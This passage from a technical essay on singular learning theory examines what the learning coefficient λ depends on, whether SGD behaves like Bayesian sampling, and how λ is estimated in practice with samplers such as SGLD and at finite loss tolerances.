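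Vaintrob's evidence came from networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A network can solve this task by learning a general rule or by memorizing the training examples. Some networks that could learn the rule memorize anyway, and Vaintrob saw no way to explain this without treating SGD and sampling as very different processes. Skalse replied that the memorizing solution has some posterior probability, so a sampler would also find it occasionally. He asked whether networks memorize more often than the theory predicts.

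Skalse is right to ask, because a few memorizing networks are weak evidence until someone compares their frequency with a posterior probability. Suppose that two solutions fit 1,000 training examples equally well and that their free energies differ only because one has a learning coefficient λ higher by 10. The difference is 10 log 1,000, or about 69, so a sampler would return the solution with the higher coefficient about once in 10³⁰ runs. If SGD reached it even once in a thousand runs, it could not be sampling from that posterior. With a much smaller gap in λ, or a large difference in the bounded terms, the same frequency might be consistent with posterior sampling. Neither Vaintrob nor Skalse gave the figures for modular addition.

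### What the defenders concede

The defenders agree with much of this. Lau and colleagues call the link to generalization outside the Bayesian setting unknown. In reply to Skalse, they also accept that a bias towards low λ would not by itself explain why neural networks tend to learn simple functions. λ measures how complex a solution is for a particular model to implement, and a different model could have a different bias. They agree that it is "tautological" to call the preferred solutions simple because they have low λ. They think λ may measure something less model-dependent in neural networks, but they leave this to future work.

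Murfet grants that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD lacks a rigorous justification, and he told Filan that he did not expect a general solution soon. He also distinguished two cases. If two solutions lie far apart in parameter space, the choice between them depends on the whole course of training, and a posterior preference for one may be very hard to translate into a prediction about SGD. If training reaches a point where it can go one of two similar ways, one simpler and the other more accurate, the posterior gives a testable prediction. In the toy model of superposition, SGD seemed to do what the posterior favoured, but Murfet called this "very unclear in general".

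In September 2026, Levine still called it "a central open question" whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. Both sides therefore agree that a mechanism is missing. They disagree more about how useful λ is without one.

### Three claims that people run together

Part of the argument is at cross purposes, because "λ applies to neural networks" can mean any of three things:

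- λ is well defined without a posterior.
- λ describes a trained network usefully.
- λ predicts what training will do.

The volume law establishes the first claim for an analytic loss at a local minimum, and none of the sceptics' objections applies to it. The second claim needs support from measurements, such as estimates of λ that change when other evidence shows that a network has acquired a new ability. The third is about the optimizer, so it needs either a theorem about SGD or predictions that hold up across many training runs.

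The noiseless run on a²b² ended at a = √3, b = 0 because of its starting point and the conservation law. The value λ = 1/2 correctly describes how the near-optimal volume around that endpoint scales, but it doesn't explain why the run stopped there, since λ is also 1/2 at every other minimum, including the crossing.

Murfet's defence of λ rests mainly on the second claim. He told Filan that λ has a sensible interpretation in terms of how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, and that this interpretation doesn't depend on a link between SGD and the posterior. If λ turns out to track the development of internal structure in many systems, he expects the question of whether SGD provably imitates the posterior to seem "a little bit academic". This defence is reasonable if λ is used as a measuring instrument, but it would not be enough for predicting which of two solutions a training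 run will reach. The commenters who asked for a mechanism wanted something like that kind of prediction.

Five more specific disputes bear on these claims:

- What does λ depend on? Skalse built a polynomial model in which the solution with the lowest λ is the one that looks most complicated, so a low value need not mean a simple function.
- Can anyone measure λ in a real network, and at what loss tolerance? The definition takes the tolerance to zero, while Vaintrob thinks that realistic networks are close enough to the limit for approximate singularities to show up.
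- Do optimizers respond to the way volume scales? *Almost Bayesian* (2025) calls the relation between SGD and the Bayesian theory unclear, and proposes that λ affects which regions SGD can reach.
- How much of the theory's result on generalization error survives for a single trained network, which does not average its predictions over a posterior?
- Do abrupt changes during training have anything to do with Bayesian phase transitions, which depend on the number of samples and not on the number of training steps? Skalse, for all his doubts about generalization, thought that the theory might be useful here.

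## What the coefficient depends on: measure, coordinates, data and function

Furman and Lau call λ an invariant because it keeps its value under any smooth change of parameter coordinates and under almost any choice of prior. It can change if the same functions are parameterized in a way that isn't just a smooth change of coordinates, or if the training data changes.

### Smooth changes of coordinates

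Suppose that one person describes a network by parameters w and another by parameters v = ψ(w), where ψ is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Corresponding parameters compute the same function, so they have the same loss. Let V(ε) and Ṽ(ε) be the near-optimal volumes that the two people find around the same minimum. The change-of-variables formula gives

Ṽ(ε) = ∫ |det Dψ(w)| dw, over all w near w\* with L(w) − L(w\*) < ε

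The Jacobian determinant det Dψ is never zero, because ψ has a smooth inverse. On a small closed ball around w\*, its size therefore lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂, so

c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε)

Lau and colleagues use this inequality to prove that λ is invariant. If the two volumes had different exponents, or different powers of the logarithm, their ratio would go to zero or infinity as ε shrinks. But the ratio stays between c₁ and c₂, so both λ and m are the same in the two descriptions.

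ψ does change the volume itself. If ψ multiplies the volume of the region around a minimum by 1,000 at every tolerance, the region takes about ten fewer bits to specify, but the number of extra bits needed each time ε is halved stays the same. Lau and colleagues note that the invariance holds only in the limit as ε goes to 0, not for V(ε) at any fixed tolerance.

This matters when comparing solutions. The two regions from the earlier example, with volumes 100ε and 0.01ε^(1/2), are equal at ε = 10⁻⁸. Coordinates that multiply the second region's volume by 100 turn it into ε^(1/2), and the two are then equal at ε = 10⁻⁴. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the first region is therefore larger in the original coordinates and the second is larger in the new ones, even though the exponents do not change.

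### The rescaling objection to flatness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) raised a well-known objection to measuring flatness by the Hessian. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the output by 100. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the curvature a great deal. In the earlier example with the loss (xy − 1)², this rescaling raises the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalue from 4 to about 20,000.

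They make the same point with weight normalization, which writes a weight vector as a length times a direction v/‖v‖. The length of v doesn't affect the function, but the curvature with respect to v falls as v gets longer. Every minimum is therefore equivalent to others that are arbitrarily sharp or flat, as measured by the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian. The near-optimal region also has infinite volume, because v can be arbitrarily long. The definition of λ avoids the infinite volume because it uses only the volume inside a small ball.

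λ passes the rescaling test, since both operations are smooth and invertible. Flatness measures are harder to repair. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization for deep neural networks* (2021) notes that other transformations, such as rescaling neuron by neuron, can still change them, and calls the general problem unsolved.

But invariance is not always an advantage. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling changes the gradient as well as the Hessian, so the same objection would apply to gradient-based training. For example, gradient descent on the loss w² with learning rate 0.1 multiplies w by 0.8 at each step and converges. If w = 10u, the loss is 100u², and the same learning rate multiplies u by −19 at each step and diverges. λ is 1/2 in both cases, so it can't by itself predict the behaviour of an optimizer that depends on the choice of coordinates.

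### Which priors change λ

If the prior density lies between two positive constants near the minimum, the prior-weighted near-optimal volume lies between those constants times V(ε), so by the same inequality λ and m do not change. A Gaussian prior of any width meets this condition near every parameter.

A prior that vanishes at the minimum can raise λ, and one that goes to infinity there can lower it. With the loss w² and a density proportional to |w|^h near zero, the weighted volume shrinks as ε^((h+1)/2), so λ = (h+1)/2. A flat density (h = 0) gives 1/2, h = 2 gives 3/2, and h = −1/2 gives 1/4.

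Jeffreys' prior, which vanishes at singularities, raises λ for the one-unit network a·tanh(bx) with a zero target. Near the point where the two lines of minima cross, the prior's density is proportional to |a||b|³ and the loss behaves like a²b². The monomial rule therefore gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for b. The smaller value is λ = 1, the same as for a regular model with two parameters, whereas a uniform density gives 1/2. Statisticians like Jeffreys' prior because it gives the same distribution over models in any coordinates, but under it the crossing has no advantage over a regular minimum. Anyone who calls λ a property of the landscape alone therefore assumes a uniform measure on the weights, or one that differs from it by a bounded factor.

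A penalty on large weights can change λ if it is part of the loss. Adding γ(a² + b²) to a²b², for a fixed γ > 0, gives the loss an ordinary quadratic minimum at the origin and raises λ from 1/2 to 1. A Gaussian prior also favours small weights, but its influence does not grow with the number of examples, so it leaves λ at 1/2.

### One function, several coefficients

Changing a model's parametrization can change λ, even when the functions and the data stay the same. If the model is f(x) = wx with w ≥ 0 and the true function is zero, the loss is proportional to w², so λ = 1/2. If the same functions are written as f(x) = u²x, the loss is proportional to u⁴. The parameters with loss below ε are then those with |u| < ε^(1/4), up to a constant, so λ = 1/4.

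The invariance proof doesn't apply here because the Jacobian of w = u² is 2u, which is zero at the minimum. Away from u = 0, the substitution doesn't change λ. For example, if the true slope is 1, the loss near u = 1 is about 4(u − 1)², and λ is 1/2 in both models. Whether squaring the parameter halves λ therefore depends on the true function.

Resolution of singularities also uses substitutions that are not invertible everywhere, but these leave λ unchanged because the integral includes the Jacobian as an extra factor. Here that factor is 2u, and the monomial rule gives (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, the original value. If u is instead the model's own parameter, with a uniform measure, the factor is absent. In terms of w, this measure has density proportional to w^(−1/2), the case h = −1/2 above. Reparametrizing a model can therefore change λ, even though changing variables within the integral does not.

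Even within one model, one function can have several coefficients. If f(x) = ab²x and the true function is zero, the loss has the same form as the earlier x²y⁴. All its minima compute the zero function, but some have λ = 1/4 and others have λ = 1/2. So it is, as Skalse put it, "a type error to describe a function as having low RLCT".

### The data distribution and the sample

In a singular model, λ also depends on the data distribution through the population loss, so the inputs matter as well as the target. Consider f = ax₁ + bx₂, where the true function is zero. If the two inputs vary independently, with mean zero and the same variance, the loss is proportional to a² + b² and λ = 1. If x₂ always equals x₁, only the sum a + b affects the output, and λ = 1/2.

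If the two inputs have a correlation of 0.999999 instead, λ is 1 again, although moving along a = −b still barely changes the loss. An arbitrarily small change in the data can therefore make λ jump. The post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* compares asking for the singularity behind a task to asking for the polynomial degree of a function. Adding 10⁻⁹x¹⁰ to x² raises the degree from 2 to 10, but the two functions are almost identical between −1 and 1.

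Training also uses a finite sample, and the empirical loss can have a different volume exponent from the population loss. For example, a linear regression might have 1,000 weights and 100 examples in general position, with zero as the true function and no noise. The empirical loss is then zero on a 900-dimensional subspace, so its volume exponent is 100/2 = 50. If the inputs vary in every direction, the population loss has a single minimum and λ = 1,000/2 = 500. The exponents agree once there are at least 1,000 examples. This is consistent with Watanabe's theorem because the theorem keeps the model fixed while the sample grows.

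Larsson also notes that the Bayesian theory concerns singularities of the population loss, whereas his own analysis of training concerns those of the empirical loss on a fixed dataset. He calls connecting the two rigorously an interesting open problem.

The difference also qualifies the claim that λ exists regardless of how a network was trained. SGD lowers the empirical loss, and the point w\* it reaches need not be a local minimum of the population loss L. If L still slopes at w\*, about half of any small ball around w\* has lower loss. The set of parameters with L(w) − L(w\*) < ε then fills about half the ball even as ε goes to zero, so the exponent is no longer informative. Strictly, a λ defined by the population loss describes a local minimum near the trained network, if there is one.

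### Losses that are not analytic

The volume law assumes an analytic loss, and smoothness alone is not enough. The function e^(−1/w²), set to zero at w = 0, has derivatives of every order, but it is so flat at its minimum that

V(ε) = 2/√(log(1/ε))

This shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε, so no positive λ exists.

A network with tanh units computes an analytic function of its weights, but a ReLU network doesn't, because a ReLU has a kink. Averaging over many inputs smooths the kink but doesn't always make the loss analytic. Suppose the true function is a ReLU with its kink at zero, the model is a ReLU with its kink at b, and x is uniform between −1 and 1. Up to a factor of 1/2, the mean squared error near b = 0 is b² − (2/3)b³ for positive b and b² − (1/3)b³ for negative b. The third derivative jumps at zero, so the loss isn't analytic there. Its volume exponent is still 1/2,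 because the quadratic term dominates.

V(ε) can also follow a power law when the loss has a sharper kink, but the usual bounds on the exponent can fail. For the loss |w|, V(ε) = 2ε, so the exponent is 1, whereas a smooth loss with one parameter has an exponent of at most d/2 = 1/2. Lau and colleagues describe the technical assumptions of the Bayesian theory as sufficient but not necessary for many of its results. But Larsson says that analyticity is essential to his results about training and that non-analytic activations would need a separate theory.

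### Skalse's polynomials

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, tried to show that low λ need not mean a simple function. His example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree four. In the corrected version, the constant term is a product of five parameters, the coefficient of x is a product of four, and so on down to a single parameter for x⁴. The only data point is (1, 1). The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and most people would consider the constant the simplest. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because many parameters can move freely while the lower-order coefficients stay at zero.

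His example doesn't quite work. With one data point, the loss is (f(1) − 1)². Wherever f(1) = 1, at least one coefficient is nonzero, and a small change in any of that coefficient's factors changes f(1) proportionally. The solutions therefore form a smooth surface of codimension one, and λ is 1/2 at every solution.

With enough different inputs to determine all five coefficients, the loss behaves like the sum of their squared errors. The integral Z(β) then splits into five factors, up to constants, and their exponents add. Each coefficient contributes 1/2, whether or not its true value is zero, so λ = 5/2 for every polynomial in the model. When a coefficient's true value is zero, having more parameters multiply together to make it raises the multiplicity but doesn't change λ.

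The example works if each polynomial coefficient is a power of a single parameter instead of a product, with the constant term the fifth power of one parameter, the coefficient of x the fourth power of another, and so on. A zero coefficient that is a k-th power contributes only 1/(2k) to the learning coefficient. The next table gives the learning coefficient at the most degenerate parameter for each true function.

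| True function | λ with products | m with products | λ with powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 | 1.54 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 | 1.52 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 | 1.48 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 | 1.39 |
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 | 1.14 |

Skalse's original learner does lean towards x⁴ when it has only one data point, but because of how the whole parameter space maps onto functions, not because of λ. If each parameter is uniform between −1 and 1, a product of five has an average size of 1/32, while a single parameter has an average size of 1/2. Among random polynomials that pass through (1, 1), the x⁴ term therefore supplies more than half of the value at x = 1 on average. Skalse thinks researchers should study this mapping from parameters to functions.

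Foré found the criticism puzzling because Skalse accused the theory of ignoring the map from parameters to functions, but then relied on λ depending on that map. In the product model, however, λ does not reflect the part of the map that produces the bias.

### Complexity for a model and complexity of a task

Lau and colleagues accept Skalse's general point and give a cleaner example of their own:

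f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function. If f₁ is the true function, the minimum is at w = 1, where the loss is proportional to (1 − w⁸)² ≈ 64(1 − w)², and λ = 1/2. If f₂ is the true function, the minimum is at w = 0, the loss is proportional to w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16.

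Suppose that the mean squared difference between f₁ and f₂ is 1. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, about 32% of the possible values of w are close enough to f₂, but only about 0.001% are close enough to f₁. The random table is therefore much easier to approximate than the identity in this model. This advantage disappears if the parameter is v = w⁸ instead, because λ is then 1/2 at both functions.

Murfet had made a similar distinction in his reply to Skalse, saying that Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to describe a function from scratch, not to refine a nearly optimal parameter within one model. Another commenter objected that Kolmogorov complexity is relative too, since it depends on the computer that runs the programs. Changing the computer changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed constant, and the commenter conjectured that a similar bound relates the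 values of λ in two classes of model. Skalse suspected that such a bound would be trivial, because λ already has a minimum and a maximum within each model. This is a serious problem for the analogy, because a fixed constant matters less and less as programs get longer, and program lengths have no upper limit, while λ can't exceed d/2 in a smooth model.

There are better reasons to expect a link between simplicity and low λ in neural networks. Lau and colleagues suggest that a network's weights are closer to source code than to tuning constants. A commenter on Skalse's post gave the example of fitting a network with four hidden units to data generated by a network with three. The extra unit can copy another unit's incoming weights and split its outgoing weight with it in any proportion, or it can have zero outgoing weight and any incoming weights. A target that needs all four units leaves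 less freedom, so simpler targets should tend to have lower λ.

Another commenter described something similar in ReLU networks with one input, which compute functions made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears, and the point where they meet can move without changing the function. This is possible only for some weights. The commenter suspected that the polynomial example was unusual because its symmetries are the same everywhere.

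Skalse agreed that his example was pathological and thought that low λ "almost certainly is correlated with simplicity" in neural networks. He still objected that this correlation is an assumption about networks that does not follow from the theorems. He is right, because the w⁸ model satisfies the theory's assumptions and favours the complicated function. λ measures how much precision a solution needs in a given model, and any connection to the complexity of the task must come from facts about that model.

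For networks whose true λ they could not calculate, Lau and colleagues compare estimates between models that share a context, for example by varying only the batch size. A difference in λ between two architectures is harder to interpret, because it may come from how each parameterizes its functions.

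## Measuring the coefficient, and at what loss tolerance

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a typical trained network, so researchers estimate it. The usual estimator, introduced by Lau and colleagues, draws samples from a posterior, which seems to count against the claim that λ needs no posterior.

### The estimator

The estimator relies on the heat-capacity relation from the physical interpretation of λ. A sampler draws parameters near a minimum w\* with density proportional to e^(−tK(w)), where K is the excess loss and t is large. The average excess loss of the samples is about λ/t, so multiplying it by t gives approximately λ. When the near-optimal volume grows as ε^λ, the excess loss of the samples follows a gamma distribution with variance λ/t².

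For a network, Lau and colleagues sample from the localized density

p(w) ∝ exp[ −nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖² ]

Here n is the number of training examples, β is an inverse temperature, and the localization strength γ controls how tightly the samples stay around w\*. The product nβ takes the place of t. Their estimator is

λ̂ = nβ ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w\*) )

where E is the average over the localized density and β = 1/log n. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000. An estimate of 100 then means that the sampled parameters have an average loss only about 0.0014 above the loss at w\*.

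The formula would not work with the ordinary posterior (β = 1), even for a regular model with d parameters. The parameter that best fits the sample also fits some of the noise, so its total loss (n times the average loss) is about d/2 lower than that of the true optimum w\*. The ordinary posterior centres on that parameter, and its spread adds d/2 to the total loss, which cancels this difference and makes the formula give about zero. At β = 1/log n, the spread adds (d/2) log n instead, and the estimate is (d/2)(1 − 1/log n), which is about 7% too low for a million examples. This offset disappears if w\* minimizes the empirical loss, as a fully trained network roughly does.

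The guarantee is weaker for singular models. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) reviews two earlier estimators, by Watanabe and by Imai, for which the proven error shrinks only as 1/√(log n). At that rate, halving the error obtained with a million examples would require about 10²⁴ examples. Takio and Suzuki's own estimator had less bias and variance in two small models, but it has the same proven rate and still requires sampling from a posterior.

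For large networks, Lau and colleagues sample with SGLD. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = −(η/2) [ nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w\*) ] + √η ξ

where L_B is the average loss on a small batch of examples, η is the step size and ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The first term in the brackets pulls the weights towards lower loss, the second pulls them back towards w\*, and ξ kicks them in a random direction. The chain starts at w\*. After discarding the early steps, one averages the loss over the rest.

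### Does the sampler bring the posterior back in?

Defenders answer that the sampler only probes the landscape. It takes w\* as given, so w\* can come from SGD, another optimizer or a random number generator. Similarly, π is a property of circles even though people can estimate it by scattering random points over a square and counting how many fall inside a circle.

The sampler needs a posterior-like density only to perturb the weights in a way that adapts to the loss landscape. Lau and colleagues compare this with older flatness measures, which add Gaussian noise of a fixed variance σ² to every weight. For small σ, the average rise in loss is about σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, so these measures mostly detect curvature. Samples from the localized density spread out along the valleys of a loss like x²y², whereas the Gaussian noise has the same spread whatever the shape of the loss.

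However, the sampler explores the empirical loss L_n, while λ is a property of the population loss. In the earlier linear regression with 1,000 weights and 100 noiseless examples, λ̂ would be about 50, although λ is 500. The experimenter also has to choose β and γ, which set the scale at which the sampler probes the landscape.

### Checks against known values

Furman and Lau first compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an older sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step and rejects some moves to correct numerical errors. On a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones. The agreement is reassuring because SGLD's use of small batches removes its formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. It doesn't show that either estimate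 was correct, because nobody knows the network's true λ.

Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no activation function between them, allow a stricter test. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficients in 2024. For two 100-by-100 matrices, which have 20,000 parameters, the formula gives λ = 3,750 if the true function is zero and λ = 5,000 if it is a linear map of full rank. A regular model of that size would have λ = 10,000.

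Lau and colleagues generated several hundred deep linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters and up to 40 hidden layers. They drew the weights at random, reduced the rank of about half the matrices, and sampled up to a million training examples from each network. Their estimates of λ closely followed Aoyagi's values across the whole range. The estimates were still accurate when the researchers trained a network with SGD and estimated λ at the point it reached, even though they used the same data for both.

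This is strong evidence that the method can work in very large models. But Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, the lowest local value among all optimal parameters, while the estimates are local. In the two-matrix example with a zero target, λ is 3,750 where both matrices are zero, but 5,000 where one is zero and the other is invertible. Lau and colleagues did not expect large differences of this kind but could not rule them out.

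*From Global to Local*, a 2025 benchmark, tests samplers at points with different, known degrees of degeneracy within a single linear network. It compares five samplers on models with up to about 100 million parameters. The best was a version of SGLD that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, as the optimizer RMSProp does.

The benchmark also notes that existing proofs of SGLD's convergence don't cover deep linear networks, because they assume that the gradient doesn't grow too fast far from the minimum, and in these networks it does. With the loss w⁴, for example, if w² is larger than 1/(ηt), a gradient step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than where it started, and the next step overshoots by even more. Chains that stay close to w\* usually avoid this, but no theorem explains why their estimates are as good as they are.

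A less favourable test came in August 2026. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara calculated λ exactly for small two-parameter networks whose units raise their input to a power and whose layers all share one weight matrix. SGLD underestimated λ in every case where it ran stably. For networks with squaring units, the error grew from 9.7% with one layer to 75.2% with five. The true λ for the five-layer network is 3/124, or about 0.024, and SGLD gave 0.006.

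Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same sampler settings throughout and note that such estimators are sensitive to these settings. The chains may have been too short. With one layer, the loss behaves roughly like u² + v⁴ in suitable coordinates, but with five it behaves like u⁶² + v¹²⁴, which stays very flat until u or v is close to 1. Their chains took 10,000 steps of size 10⁻⁵, so random noise alone would move each parameter only about 0.3 from its starting point.

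Lau and colleagues warn that a chain with too few steps, or steps that are too small, gives too low an estimate. They recommend waiting until the sampled loss stops rising and checking the step size with the acceptance rule from MALA. They also found that the settings had to change with model size. In a network with unknown λ, these checks can reveal a bad chain, but passing them doesn't prove that the chain has explored every important direction.

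### How tightly to hold the samples

The theorem behind the estimator restricts the samples to a small closed ball around w\*. The practical method replaces the ball with the Gaussian term in γ, which favours nearby parameters but doesn't exclude distant ones. Lau and colleagues prove a free energy formula for this version too, with its own coefficient in place of λ. This coefficient is conjectured to equal the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ.

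A single direction with excess loss aw² shows what γ does. Exact sampling gives

λ̂ = nβa / (2nβa + γ)

A direction's contribution to the estimate is close to the correct value of 1/2 if γ is small compared with 2nβa. If the two are equal, the contribution is 1/4, and for much larger γ it approaches zero. With a million examples and γ = 1, a direction needs a second derivative well above 0.000014 to count in full. The localization term therefore makes the estimate undercount weakly curved directions, as well as keeping the samples nearby.

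A smaller γ isn't always safer, because the chain can then drift towards a different solution. *Almost Bayesian* notes that enlarging the neighbourhood can never raise the true coefficient λ, whereas loosening the localization in the formula above raises the estimate λ̂.

Sometimes γ hardly matters because the chain is too short for the samples to spread as far as γ would allow. In the tests with about 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ with γ = 1. In a direction where the loss is flat, the samples should eventually reach a standard deviation of 1, but the random noise adds up to a standard deviation of only about 0.03 over the run.

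### Checkpoints that are not minima

Researchers often want λ̂ at checkpoints saved during training, when the network usually hasn't reached a minimum. The sampler may then find parameters with lower loss than w\*, and if it spends enough time there, λ̂ is negative. A true learning coefficient can't be negative, so *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) treats such an estimate as a sign that w\* is not a minimum. According to Lau and colleagues, λ̂ can be negative even at a local minimum, if the chain moves to one with lower loss. In their image-classifier experiments, they removed negative and divergent estimates by hand and report that these were rare.

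Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the simplest case, a loss that is a plain slope with gradient g and no curvature at all. Write h for the width of the localizing Gaussian, so that γ = 1/h², and t for nβ. The slope shifts the centre of the samples downhill by th²g, which lowers the average loss by th²‖g‖². The estimate is therefore

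λ̂ = −t²h²‖g‖²

With t = 10,000, h = 0.01 and a gradient of length 0.1, this is −100. Halving h changes it to −25. The landscape is the same sloping plane in both cases, so neither number measures degeneracy.

In 2019, Imai proposed an estimator that avoids the reference loss L_n(w\*). It uses the variance of the gamma distribution instead of its mean, so λ̂ = t² Var[L_n(w)]. This estimate is never negative, but it doesn't solve the problem of the slope, where it gives +100 in the example above.

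The variance is also sensitive to noise. If each loss measurement uses a different small batch, the measurements vary even when the weights stay fixed, and the factor t² magnifies that variation. Cai corrects for this by measuring the loss on several fresh batches at each sampled parameter, estimating how much those measurements vary, and subtracting the corresponding part of the variance. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, this correction removed 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell in all five training runs, while the corrected one rose from a low point in mid-training.

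The correction makes the estimate unbiased for the variance of the loss along the path the chain took. That path may still not represent the localized density, and the checkpoint may not have a learning coefficient to estimate. Cai therefore treats the result as a measurement at a particular scale and uses λ only for the limit at a genuine minimum.

### Routes without a posterior

The most direct alternative is to derive the coefficient algebraically. Mathematicians have found formulas for several families of models, and *Asymptotics for Model Selection in Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis* (2026) recently added one for probabilistic principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding the main directions of variation in data.

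Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues have an algorithm that computes λ for any polynomial loss with two parameters. It plots each term x^a y^b as the point (a, b), adds the quadrant above and to the right of each point, and takes the convex hull of these quadrants. In suitable coordinates, if the diagonal first meets this region at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. For x²y⁴, the region has its corner at (2, 4), the diagonal meets it at (4, 4), and λ = 1/4. For x² + y², the diagonal meets the segment between (2, 0) and (0, 2) at (1, 1), and λ = 1.

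The coordinates matter because this method also gives 1 for (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², whose λ is 1/2. Taking x + y as a new variable gives the right answer. The algorithm finds such substitutions automatically, and the paper proves that it needs only finitely many. But some test cases did not finish within an hour, and the method doesn't extend to networks with thousands of parameters.

Bounds are easier to get than exact values. If the Hessian at a minimum has rank r and the model has d parameters, then

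r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4

These bounds hold for any analytic loss at a local minimum. The lower bound comes from the comparison of λ with curvature. For the upper bound, a change of coordinates splits the excess loss into r squares, which contribute r/2, and a remainder that depends only on the other d − r variables. The remainder has no quadratic part, and it can't start with cubic terms because those would make it negative somewhere. So it is at most a constant times the fourth power of the distance from the minimum, and contributes at most (d − r)/4.

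The bounds are tight if the Hessian has nearly full rank, but wide if the network is very degenerate. With a million parameters and a rank of 10,000, λ could be anywhere between 5,000 and 252,500. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds at singular points of one kind of three-layer network, because an earlier formula applied only at nonsingular points and sometimes gave values far above the known ones.

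*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) obtains the missing higher-order information from a single saved network. The method looks for a direction the network has stopped using, moves the weights a distance s along it, and measures how the Fisher information in that direction grows. If the loss rises as s^(2k), the Fisher information rises as s^(2(k−1)), so the slope on a log–log plot gives the order k. By itself, such a direction contributes 1/(2k) to λ.

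In one transformer block, where theory predicted k = 2, the method gave 1.95. A scan along a single weight gave 1.26, because the unused direction was a combination of many weights. Shirodkar explains that the orders alone don't determine λ, because contributions add only when the directions are independent. Two directions of order 1 give λ = 1 for x² + y², where they are independent, but λ = 1/2 for x²y², where they cross. The method therefore gives a total λ only for networks whose crossings someone can work out, and Shirodkar treats it as a complement to sampling.

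One can also try to measure the near-optimal volume directly. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start at the trained weights and move in random directions until the network's behaviour changes by more than a tolerance. In a model with N parameters, the volume is proportional to the Nth power of the distance moved, averaged over directions. This average is very hard to estimate because, when N = 1,000, a direction with a 10% longer distance counts about 10⁴¹ times as much. Scherlis and Belrose report that the plain estimate is almost always millions of orders of magnitude too small. They get larger, and therefore better, estimates by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for that choice.

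They usually set the tolerance on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the original and altered networks. This divergence is zero at the trained weights by definition, so the method works at checkpoints that aren't minima. However, the method measures volume, and λ is a rate of change of volume. To get λ from two such measurements, the errors at the two tolerances would have to nearly cancel.

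### The exponent at a finite tolerance

All these methods, apart from exact algebra, run into the question of scale. Consider the loss

K(w) = 10⁻⁶w² + w⁴

The quadratic term dominates close enough to zero, so λ = 1/2. But the two terms are equal at w = 0.001, where each is 10⁻¹². At larger losses, the quartic term dominates and the volume behaves as if λ were 1/4. The next table gives the local exponent, the slope of log V(ε) against log ε at a particular tolerance.

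| Tolerance ε | Local exponent |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.251 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.262 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.36 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.495 |

A perfect sampler with a million examples and negligible localization would give λ̂ = 0.25. It would need about 3 × 10¹³ examples to reach even 0.37. The Hessian bounds have the same problem. The exact rank is 1, so λ is at least 1/2, but rounding the tiny second derivative to zero gives a rank of 0 and the false bound that λ is at most 1/4.

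Logarithmic terms can cause a smaller discrepancy between the estimate and λ. For x²y² on the square from −1 to 1, where λ = 1/2 and m = 2, perfect sampling at t = 10,000 gives an estimate of about 0.41. Cai's tests on the same loss allow for a shift of this kind.

Vaintrob bases his criticism on this gap. He argues that λ̂ is a finite-temperature quantity and that the limiting theory can mispredict it even for Bayesian learning, so his point is separate from the dispute about whether SGD resembles a posterior. With the loss above, a Bayesian learner's complexity penalty grows roughly as ¼ log n until n is around 10¹². Watanabe's formula gives ½ log n, which is correct in the limit but wrong at any sample size such a learner is likely to have.

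The defenders' best reply is that the exponent at a realistic tolerance is often the more useful number. In the earlier model with two inputs, λ is 1 when their correlation is 0.999999 and 1/2 when it is perfect. With a million examples, γ = 1 and noise of variance 1, the estimator would give about 0.53 and 0.50 respectively, and the model's behaviour at that scale also hardly changes. Murfet defends λ as a measure of how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, and this defence also applies to λ̂ without taking the limit.

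Lau and colleagues already partly rely on this when they compare estimates between similar networks. They also mention the "learning capacity", a related quantity that other researchers define at a finite sample size and study as that size changes.

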